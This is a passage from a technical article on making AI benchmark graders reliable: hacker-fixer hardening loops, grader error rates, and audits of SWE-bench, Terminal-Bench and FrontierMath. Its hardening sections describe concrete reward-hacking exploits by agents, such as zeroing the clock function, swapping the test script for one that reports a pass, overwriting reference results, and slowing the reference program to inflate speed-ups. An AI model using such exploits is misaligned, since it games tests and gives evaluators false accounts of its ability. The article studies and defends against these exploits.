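2. **Patch.** The fixer reads the record of the successful attack and the grader's code, then changes the grader to block the exploit. If it decides that the attacker solved the task honestly, it makes no change. Three such decisions in a row also stop the loop.
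3. **Validation.** The solver attempts the task once with the patched grader. If it passes, the patch stays. If it fails, the loop discards the patch and gives the fixer the record of the failure.

The loop allows up to ten of these rounds. Repetition matters because a task often has several loopholes, and an attacker that has found an easy one can keep using it until a patch closes it, which leaves the others undiscovered.

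Zhong and colleagues added two features to find more exploits. For the first eight rounds, the attacker can read the grader's code, which partly makes up for its being weaker than the models the grader will face later. After that, it has to attack without the code, as a model under test normally would.

The fixers also share patches across tasks. KernelBench, for example, measures how fast a model's GPU program runs, and all its tasks use the same timing code. A program can replace the clock function with one that always returns zero, which makes the program appear infinitely fast. One fixer can put a general repair in a common store, so that a hundred fixers don't have to solve this problem separately. The other tasks then import the repair in an extra round that has no attack. Extra rounds don't count towards the limit of ten, and the KernelBench run had 14 rounds in all.

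Zhong and colleagues ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash and tested the repaired graders against Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model that could not see the grader's code. Some attacks used exploits that other people had published, and others used no hints. The solver pass rate is the share of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts that the grader accepted.

| | KernelBench, before | KernelBench, after | Terminal-Bench, before | Terminal-Bench, after |
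|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks with known exploits | 62% | 0% | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without hints | 76% | 0% | 39% | 17% |
| Solver pass rate | 98% | 98%, after a further repair | 76% | 65% |

The KernelBench results come from 133 attacks based on 15 known exploits, 49 attacks without hints and 49 honest attempts. All were on one task, matrix multiplication. Zhong and colleagues argue that one task is enough because every task uses the same grading code. The success rate of Claude Opus 4.7, another strong attacker, also fell from 61% to 0% without hints, which suggests that the repairs were not specific to Gemini models.

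Shared patches and access to the grader's code each reduced successful attacks. With neither feature, 52% of attacks on KernelBench using known exploits still succeeded, as did 20% of attacks without hints. Shared patches alone lowered these rates to 6% and 0%, and access to the code alone lowered them to 2% and 0%.

### A patch that rejected correct solutions

The KernelBench solver pass rate of 98% was reached only after an extra repair. The loop's final grader had rejected every honest attempt by both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Zhong and colleagues then asked the fixer to repair it once more, and the pass rates returned to 98% for Gemini and 92% for Opus.

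The failure occurred because the KernelBench loop saved money by using the reference solution in place of a solver. The task instructions show models how to submit their own GPU code with load_inline, a standard PyTorch function. One patch blocked attackers from inspecting the grader's code as it ran, but it also disabled a Python module that load_inline needs. The reference solution never calls that function, so it passed the validation step every time.

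In round 11, a fixer happened to write its own test program with load_inline, saw it fail, and narrowed the patch. Gemini's pass rate rose to 94%, but Opus's rose only to 22%. Opus usually set up its own connection to Nvidia's matrix library, and a different patch, which ran each timing trial in a new thread, invalidated that connection. Gemini usually relied on PyTorch's connection, which still worked. A designer who had tested the grader only with Gemini would have concluded that it accepted nearly all correct work, and a comparison of the two models would have been badly unfair to Opus. The next round imported the broader patch from another task and undid the correction.

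For the last repair, the fixer received one correct solution that the grader had rejected, and it removed both restrictions. Attack success stayed at 0% for the later versions of the grader. But when Zhong and colleagues applied the same change to the version from round 5, Gemini's attack success rate without hints rose from 0% to 61%. That version had stopped the attacks largely by rejecting correct and incorrect submissions alike. A designer who measured only attack success would have stopped repairing the grader three rounds too early.

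### Why Terminal-Bench resisted

Terminal-Bench was harder to repair, partly because its tasks have much less in common. Across the 77 tasks studied, the fixers could share patches only for the standard code around each task's own tests. A loophole in the logic of one task had to be found and closed separately.

The eight known exploits were also unusually difficult to block. People had devised them, and all eight tamper with programs or files that the grader relies on. In the most successful one, the agent leaves a background program running that waits for the test script to appear and replaces it with a script that reports a pass. This worked in 87% of attempts before the repairs and 73% after. If the agent and the grader share a machine, the agent can overwrite a patch to the tests along with the tests.

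Some tasks can't be graded reliably in their present form. One asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion, so no grader that examines only the final state can distinguish the two. The designer has to change the environment or drop the task.

The solver pass rate also fell by 11 percentage points, even though this loop used a model as the solver. In a task about repairing a logistic regression program, the fixer added a test that compared the program's calculations with a reference. This stopped attackers from faking success, but it rejected honest solutions that added regularisation, a common technique that changes the calculation. One validation attempt can easily miss such a problem. If a patch makes the grader reject a third of correct solutions, a solver that always solves the task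 still has a two-in-three chance of passing.

Wang and colleagues found a similar divide when they tested repairs with BenchJack, their tool for attacking whole benchmarks. A coding agent patched each benchmark against BenchJack's exploit, and BenchJack then attacked again. The patches stopped almost all the original exploits, so a designer who replayed only those would have thought nearly all the repairs had worked. But BenchJack found new exploits, and the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks.

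Wang and colleagues kept patching those four benchmarks, AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Within three rounds, fewer than 10% of the tasks on each were exploitable, and BenchJack could no longer exploit any on WebArena or OSWorld. These results don't show what repeated patching would do on other benchmarks, because Wang and colleagues chose the four where the first patch had worked well. On benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the agent could still interfere with the grading, and they conclude that such designs need to be rebuilt. Their loop also has no solver, so it doesn't check that the patched graders still accept correct work.

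### Separating the grader and using weaker models

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, redesigned the system before running the loop. Their system moves the grader to a separate environment and copies over only the files that the agent was supposed to produce. The fixer can change the list of files as well as the grader, which matters because an agent can still get something harmful through if the list is too broad.

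The study also tested *weak-to-strong hardening*, the use of weaker models to prepare a grader for stronger ones. Designers always have to prepare for stronger models, because a benchmark released today will be used to test models that don't exist yet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna ran the loop on terminal tasks, and the stronger GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro attacked the resulting graders. The table gives the results for Opus 5, usually the most successful attacker, on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

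| Type of attempt by Claude Opus 5 | Original grader | After separation | After the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the grader's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |
| Honest attempt | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |

Separation provided most of the protection against known exploits, because those exploits tamper with the grader's machine. Afterwards, attackers who had the list of exploits did worse than attackers with no hints. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the hints no longer applied to the changed environment. A low success rate for known exploits can therefore reflect an outdated list rather than a secure grader.

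The repairs made loopholes harder to find but left many of them open. Separation barely affected attackers who could read the grader's code, and they still succeeded 63% of the time after the loop. Results were similar on two other sets of tasks. On 53 KernelBench tasks, Opus 5's success rate fell to zero without the code but only to 81% with it. On 155 tasks from SETA, a set of automatically generated terminal tasks, it was 35% without the code and 74% with it.

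Zeng and colleagues replaced the single validation attempt with three checks. A model checks that the patch doesn't change what the task requires. The system then replays known correct solutions, all of which must pass. Finally, a solver attempts the task without seeing the grader or any earlier solution.

The last check caught an error that replay missed. In a task to build an image classifier, a patch shortened the list of files copied to the grader, and all 11 known solutions still passed. The new solver's program was also correct, but it needed a file that was no longer on the list. The system rejected the patch, and the fixer restored the file.

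The overall results show less clearly which check matters most. Removing all the checks lowered the pass rate for honest attempts from 91.2% to 71.2%, while removing only replay lowered it to 87.6%. Removing either of the other two made no difference or slightly raised it, perhaps because the remaining checks caught most of the same bad patches. A designer with a limited budget should probably start with replay, using solutions from several models, and add new solvers when possible.

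Repeated rounds were also more effective than a single large repair. When the fixer received up to 15 successful attacks at once and made one validated repair, Opus 5 still succeeded in 24.5% of attacks without hints, about twice the rate after the full loop. One KernelBench task, to compute averages quickly, shows what the extra rounds found:

1. The attacker overwrote the saved reference results with zeros and returned zeros. The fixer stopped copying that part of the agent's files.
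2. The attacker read the reference results and returned them as its own. The fixer ran the agent's program before creating them.
3. The attacker changed the reference program. The fixer moved it to a protected location.
4. The attacker gave correct results during the accuracy check and zeros during the speed test. The fixer checked the results of every timed run.
5. The attacker calculated the right result once and reused it, because every timed run had the same input. The fixer supplied a new input each time.

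The attacker had no reason to try the fifth exploit until the fourth patch required correct results in the timed runs. After the fifth patch, three more attacks failed and the loop stopped. Model costs averaged about $1.45 per task on Terminal-Bench and $4.42 on KernelBench, not counting some of the reviews. Many designers could therefore afford to run the loop before every release.

### What zero successes prove

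An attack success rate of 0% in a test doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If each attempt has a probability p of succeeding and the attempts are independent, the probability that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability is only 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true rate were higher than this, a run of n failures would happen less than 5% of the time.

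| Attempts, all unsuccessful | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 49 | 6% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The 49 failed attacks without hints on KernelBench are therefore consistent with a true success rate of up to about 6%. The same reasoning doesn't apply to the 133 attacks with known exploits, because they were about nine attempts at each of 15 exploits, not 133 independent samples of what an attacker might try.

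Three failed attacks are enough to end the hacker-fixer loop, but they are weak evidence that a task is secure. Zeng and colleagues report that Opus 5 had exploited 295 tasks across the three benchmarks without hints, and that 201 of them withstood three new attempts each after hardening. For any one of those 201 tasks, the true success rate of attacks could still be as high as 63%. The success rate over all the tasks is better evidence because it is based on hundreds of attempts and includes the tasks where attacks succeeded.

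Even a low exploit success rate can matter in training, where a model may attempt a task thousands of times. An exploit with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed about ten times, on average, in a thousand attempts.

The bound also applies only to attackers like those in the test. On a KernelBench task about three-dimensional average pooling, Zhong and colleagues recorded an exploit that attackers with the grader's code used twice and that none of 49 attackers without the code found. The grader calculated speed-up by dividing the reference program's running time by the submitted program's. Attackers who saw this in the code found the reference program in memory and slowed it down by making it do useless calculations before each timed run, which produced a reported speed-up of 93,862 times.

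The formula's upper bound of 6% may well be right for attackers without the code, but it does not apply to a model that can read the code, has seen the grader in its training data, or is better at guessing how speed is calculated. A designer who reports zero successes should therefore also report the number of attempts, the attacking model, and whether that model could see the grader. If the grader's code is public, the attacks should include some by a model that has read it.

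## How grader errors change the apparent difficulty of tasks

A grader that rejects correct answers makes an easy task look hard, and one that accepts wrong answers makes a hard task look easy. A designer who repairs a grader has to test the difficulty tiers again, because the earlier pass rates came from the old grader.

### How errors can reverse the tiers

Let p be the true solve rate, the share of attempts in a tier that solve the task. Let f be the false-fail rate and g the false-pass rate. The grader accepts a share 1 − f of the correct responses and a share g of the wrong ones, so the observed pass rate is

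q = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)g

Suppose the true solve rates are 80% in the easy tier, 60% in the medium tier and 30% in the hard tier. The grader rejects 30% of correct answers in the easy tier (f = 0.3), makes no mistakes in the medium tier, and accepts half of the wrong answers in the hard tier (g = 0.5). The table shows the results for 100 attempts in each tier.

| Tier | True solve rate | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | Observed pass rate |
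|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 56 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 56% |
| Medium | 60% | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60% |
| Hard | 30% | 30 of 30 | 35 of 70 | 65% |

The difficulty labels are right, but scores rise as the tasks get harder. Adding more tasks would only make this wrong order look more certain.

A false-fail rate of 0.3 is realistic, given that common rule-based graders rejected more than 40% of correct answers to general science questions. A false-pass rate of 0.5 is high for answers not written to fool the grader. But much smaller errors can reverse the order of two tiers with similar true pass rates. If the true rates are 60% for the easier tier and 50% for the harder one, a false-fail rate of 0.1 in the easier tier and a false-pass rate of 0.1 in the harder one produce scores of 54% and 55%.

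The reversal happens because the error rates differ between tiers. Rearranging the formula shows what happens when they are the same:

q = g + p(1 − f − g)

The gap between any two tiers is then multiplied by 1 − f − g, and their order reverses only if f + g exceeds 1. With both rates at 0.1, true solve rates of 80% and 30% become 74% and 34%, so the gap falls from 50 points to 40. Detecting the smaller gap with the same reliability takes about 75% more tasks.

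A designer who knows the error rates can also work backwards from the score:

p = (q − g) / (1 − f − g)

For the hard tier above, this gives (0.65 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 30%, the true rate. But the result is sensitive to errors in the estimated error rates. If the designer had estimated g as 0.6, the result would be 12.5%. The formula also doesn't show which passes are false, so it is a stopgap for when the designer can't repair the grader.

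### Tasks that looked too hard

In May 2026, the Terminal-Bench team (2026) released version 2.1 of its benchmark, which changed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Every task now had at least one pass, including several that no model had solved before. Most agents in the comparison scored higher, and Claude Code running Opus 4.6 had the largest gain, 12.1%.

Only some of these faults were in the grading:

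- In nine tasks, something the task needed from the internet had changed since the team built it.
- In eight tasks, the time or computing allowance was too small for at least one valid approach to finish reliably.
- In other tasks, the instructions didn't match the tests. One task asked for a query in PostgreSQL, a database system, while the tests expected the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

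Only the last kind of fault produces false fails. An agent that can't download a file or runs out of time hasn't solved the task, so rejecting its work is correct. Faults like these lower p in the formula but don't change f. They still make the task look harder than the problem it contains, but changing the grader won't fix them.

These faults can also make an accurate difficulty label look wrong. The moderate correlation of −0.46 between authors' ratings and pass rates came from Terminal-Bench 2.0. If an author rated a task easy but a dead link made every agent fail it, the task weakened the correlation. The correlation might be stronger on version 2.1, though a repaired task could also turn out to be easier than its author rated it.

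FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI, had even more faulty tasks. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 contains research-level problems. Expert mathematicians reviewed each problem, and Epoch AI estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 1 in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) puts the final figure at 42% after human review.

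| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

The errors were spread almost evenly across the tiers, so they probably didn't reverse the order of the tiers, but they could have hidden much of the difference between them. A model submits one answer to each problem and scores 1 or 0, so a correct solution scores 0 if the reference answer is wrong. Suppose that all the errors had this effect, and that a model could solve 80% of Tiers 1–3 and 60% of Tier 4. It would have scored about 46% and 37%, a gap of 9 points instead of 20.

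If a reference answer is wrong, every model that solves the problem loses credit, so the error tends to lower scores without changing the ranking much. *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the company Digital Applied, reports that scores were higher on the corrected set and the ranking was broadly similar.

### Errors in both directions on coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified has both false fails and false passes, and reviewers found the two kinds of error by examining different results. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because the model o3 did not consistently solve them in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in about 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

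In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow because they required details of one particular solution. For example, one test file imports a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions, so a working solution that gives the function another name crashes the tests. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide because they checked for things the description didn't ask for. One problem came from a code change that fixed three bugs, but the problem's description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that bug and failed the tests for the other two.

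A hard tier built from the problems o3 often failed would therefore have consisted of about 60% faulty problems. OpenAI chose the 138 audited problems because o3 often failed them, so the audit can't be used to estimate faults in the other 362. An audit of failures also can't measure false passes. Yu and colleagues' strengthened tests rejected 20% of the passing changes they examined on the same benchmark. To know how far to trust measured difficulty, a designer has to check samples of both the tasks that look hardest and the ones that look easiest.

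The false-fail rate can also depend on the model. GPT-5.2 solved 31 of the problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called edit_only, which the problem description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned that the real project added this parameter around that version. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass a narrow test that an equally good programmer would fail. Such tasks partly measure what was in a model's training data, so they look easier for models trained on the answer.

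OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, but later withdrew that recommendation. In the audit behind OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In a separate review, human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. That count leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass. Allowing for that, the two estimates are fairly close.

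SWE-bench Pro also has some tests that are too easy to pass. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose weak test coverage, which lets incomplete fixes pass, as the main fault. The figure for the AI agents was 4.1%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, models were also passing by copying solutions from the projects' histories, and the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for that reason.

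The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, passing every sound task would give a score of only 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests probably explain some of those passes. The rest may come from models guessing or having memorized what an overly strict test required. So progress on sound tasks could explain most of the rise, but not all of it.

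### The same answers under two scoring rules

These audits changed the tasks or the tests, whereas Pall scored the same model answers to the same IndiaFinBench tasks under two different rules. The first rule, string matching, accepts an answer if its text matches the reference exactly or closely enough, or if the two contain the same set of numbers. The second used a judge model, phi4-mini, a small Microsoft model unrelated to the twelve being tested. The judge marked all 4,128 answers to three of the four question types. The fourth type has yes-or-no answers, which don't need a judge.

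Pall also tried a combined rule that accepts an answer if either string matching or the judge does. The table shows the five models that best illustrate the differences. Tied models share a rank, and the next model takes the next number.

| Model | String matching | Judge alone | Either accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.7% (1st) | 89.7% (9th) | 96.6% (5th) |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 83.7% (3rd) | 88.7% (10th) | 98.0% (1st) |
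| Kimi K2 | 81.5% (5th) | 93.3% (5th) | 97.8% (2nd) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.1% (10th) | 94.8% (1st) | 96.6% (5th) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 75.1% (12th) | 92.4% (7th) | 98.0% (1st) |

Across the twelve models, the rankings by string matching and by the judge have a Spearman correlation of −0.273, so a model's rank under one method was no guide to its rank under the other. With so few models, the correlation is not significantly different from zero (p = 0.39) and doesn't show that the rankings are opposed.

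DeepSeek-R1-Distill came last under string matching but tied for first under the combined rule, because the judge accepted 93 of the 99 answers that string matching had rejected. The combined rule accepts any answer that either string matching or the judge accepts, so it can only raise scores. It accepts correct answers that one of them rejects, but also every wrong answer that either one accepts. The model tied for seventh under the judge alone, which could also reject answers that had matched.

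Pall argues that neither rule is the right one, because they measure different things, and recommends reporting both results. String matching measures how often the format will be right, which a company needs to know if it feeds a model's answers into a program that requires a fixed format. The judge's verdict is an estimate of whether the content is right.

However, the judge, phi4-mini, is unreliable. Pall compared it with a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and read 174 answers on which the two disagreed. He agreed with phi4-mini on 43% of them. Two other people read 62 of the disputed answers without seeing either judge's verdict, and each agreed with phi4-mini slightly less than half the time. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill, phi4-mini had accepted ten of the disputed answers, and Pall thought seven of those were wrong. Ten answers are too few to show how many of the 93 rescued answers were correct,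 but they make the tie for first place doubtful.

The judge also can't have been applying its rounding rule consistently. It was supposed to accept numbers within 1% of the reference, an allowance that can only make more answers acceptable. Yet when Pall removed the allowance and required exact numbers, eleven of the twelve models scored higher, and LLaMA-3.3-70B moved from 10th to 3rd. The main result held up better, since the two rankings had no positive correlation at any of the three tolerances Pall tried.

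IndiaFinBench's difficulty labels barely predicted the models' scores, but those scores came from string matching. If string matching rejected more correct answers in one tier than in another, the labels may be better or worse than they looked. Pall has published the judge's verdict on every answer, so anyone can retest the labels using those verdicts. If the labels predict scores poorly under both string matching and the judge's verdicts, the labels are probably at fault.

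### Finding faulty graders from the pattern of scores

A designer with thousands of tasks can't read them all, but can use the scores to choose which ones to read. A task that strong models fail and weak models pass is worth checking. Suppose six models attempt a benchmark and get these results on two of its questions.

| Model | Score on the whole benchmark | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
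| A | 90% | Pass | Fail |
| B | 80% | Pass | Fail |
| C | 70% | Pass | Pass |
| D | 50% | Fail | Fail |
| E | 40% | Pass | Pass |
| F | 30% | Fail | Pass |

The *item-total correlation* is the correlation between models' results on one question and their total scores. It is 0.65 for question 1 and −0.62 for question 2. Question 2 might have a wrong reference answer that weaker models reach through a common mistake, or its grader might reject a way of writing the answer that stronger models use more often.

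*Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a method. The paper, by the Stanford AI Lab researchers who found the grading faults in GSM8K, starts from the usual practice of reporting a model's average score. If that score contains all the information about a model's ability, then a single ability must govern performance on every question, and the chance of success must follow the item response formula with the same separation value a for every question. Statisticians call this the Rasch model.

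Under the Rasch model, a more able AI model is more likely to pass each question. Models that pass one question should therefore tend to pass any other, so no question should correlate negatively with another question or with the total score. Truong and colleagues compute three measures of this kind, rank the questions from most to least suspicious, and give the top of the list to experts. The calculation takes about a minute for a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

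Experts reviewed the 50 questions that the method ranked most suspicious on each of nine benchmarks, using results from 40 to 91 models per benchmark. On the benchmark where the method did best, they confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 questions, or 84%. For comparison, about 30 of the first 100 questions in GSM8K had faults, so a reviewer who picked 50 questions at random from a set with that fault rate would find about 15 faulty ones.

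Some of the confirmed faults were grading errors that fit the pattern in the table. In one GSM8K question, the grader mishandled answers like "$4.00", which penalised models that wrote prices the way the question did. In AIR-Bench, a set of safety tests, one prompt uses "bird" as slang for a woman and asks for a story that stereotypes her. Models that missed the slang and wrote about an actual bird scored better than models that understood it.

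The method only works when some models pass a task and others fail it, so it can't flag a task that every model fails because the reference answer is wrong, or one that every model passes through the same loophole. To find those, someone has to read the tasks with very high or very low pass rates, as OpenAI's engineers did with the failures on SWE-bench Verified. The method also relies on ranking models by total score, and a fault that affects many questions can distort that ranking. On the unrepaired GSM8K, for example, the method would have treated DeepSeek-R1 as one of the weakest models.

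A sound question can also look suspicious if it tests a different skill from the rest. Truong and colleagues show that correlations can be negative when a benchmark measures several abilities. For example, a small model trained on Thai text may do better than much stronger general models on a question about Thai customs. A flag is therefore a reason to read the question rather than delete it.

The method also needs many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations, because related models add little information. IndiaFinBench's twelve models would be too few. A designer with fewer models can have a language model check each question alongside its reference answer and several responses. When Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 do this for the first 100 GSM8K questions, 98% of the questions it flagged were faulty. This approach suits grading faults, which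 can't be seen from the question and reference answer alone.

### Why the grader comes first

A test of difficulty tiers uses the observed pass rate, q, to draw conclusions about the true pass rate, p. Until the designer knows that f and g are small, or at least similar across the tiers, a failed test could be caused by either the labels or the grader. A successful test can also mislead, because grader errors can put meaningless tiers in the right order. The designer therefore has to fix the grader before running the final test of the tiers.

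In the invented server benchmark, the original scores of 100%, 75% and 50% gave a p-value of 13%, which was weak evidence for the labels. When the engineer's verdicts replace the grader's two mistaken ones, all three failures are in the hard tier. Only 4 of the 220 possible arrangements of the failures put them all there, so the p-value falls to about 2%. A designer who tested the tiers before checking the grader might have relabelled questions that were already labelled well.

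An early look at the tiers is still useful for finding faulty tasks, but the designer should not change any labels at this stage.

The designer then repairs the grader, checks that it rejects exploits and still accepts correct work, and estimates the remaining error rates. The estimates should come from a random sample of responses in each tier, including both passes and fails, because an average over the whole benchmark would hide differences between tiers that can reverse their apparent order of difficulty.

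Old results may still be usable after a repair, depending on what changed. Terminal-Bench adopted a numbering scheme with version 4.0 that shows whether they are.

| What changed | What to do with old results | Number that increases |
|---|---|---|
| The set of tasks, or the instructions, data, tools or computing resources that the agent gets | Run the models again | First (4.0.0 to 5.0.0) |
| The grader | Grade the saved work again | Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) |
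| Documentation and other details that affect neither | Keep them | Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) |

Regrading takes much less compute than rerunning, but the designer must have saved the model's work. For written questions, the full response is enough. For agents, the designer needs the files or the state of the machine at the end of each run, because a transcript doesn't contain everything the grader checks. Regrading doesn't work if the agent saw the grader's verdicts during the run. On CUDABeaver, for example, a model gets feedback after each failed repair, so it would have made different attempts under a different grader.

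Most of the faults in Terminal-Bench 2.0 would have needed new runs under this scheme. If an attempt stopped early because the time limit was too short, or failed because the agent couldn't download a file, the agent would have to run the task again. Where only the tests were wrong, the designer could correct them and regrade the saved attempts.

Version 4.0 required new runs. The team gave every task the same limit of eight hours, after running the tasks with ample resources to find settings that wouldn't affect the scores. It also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because every model in the latest generation solved them in all five attempts. Removing such easy tasks helps a benchmark separate strong models, but it also lowers the average pass rate even if the models haven't changed. Scores and difficulty tiers from version 4.0 therefore can't be compared directly with those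 from version 3.0.

Once every score comes from the repaired grader, the designer repeats the test of the tiers with the same frozen labels and preferably some held-out models. If the tiers fail again, the designer can blame the labels with much more confidence. The designer should publish the results with the version number, the grader's estimated error rates in each tier and, where the tasks aren't secret, the saved responses. Anyone who later finds another fault in the grader can then rescore the responses and check whether the order of the tiers still holds.
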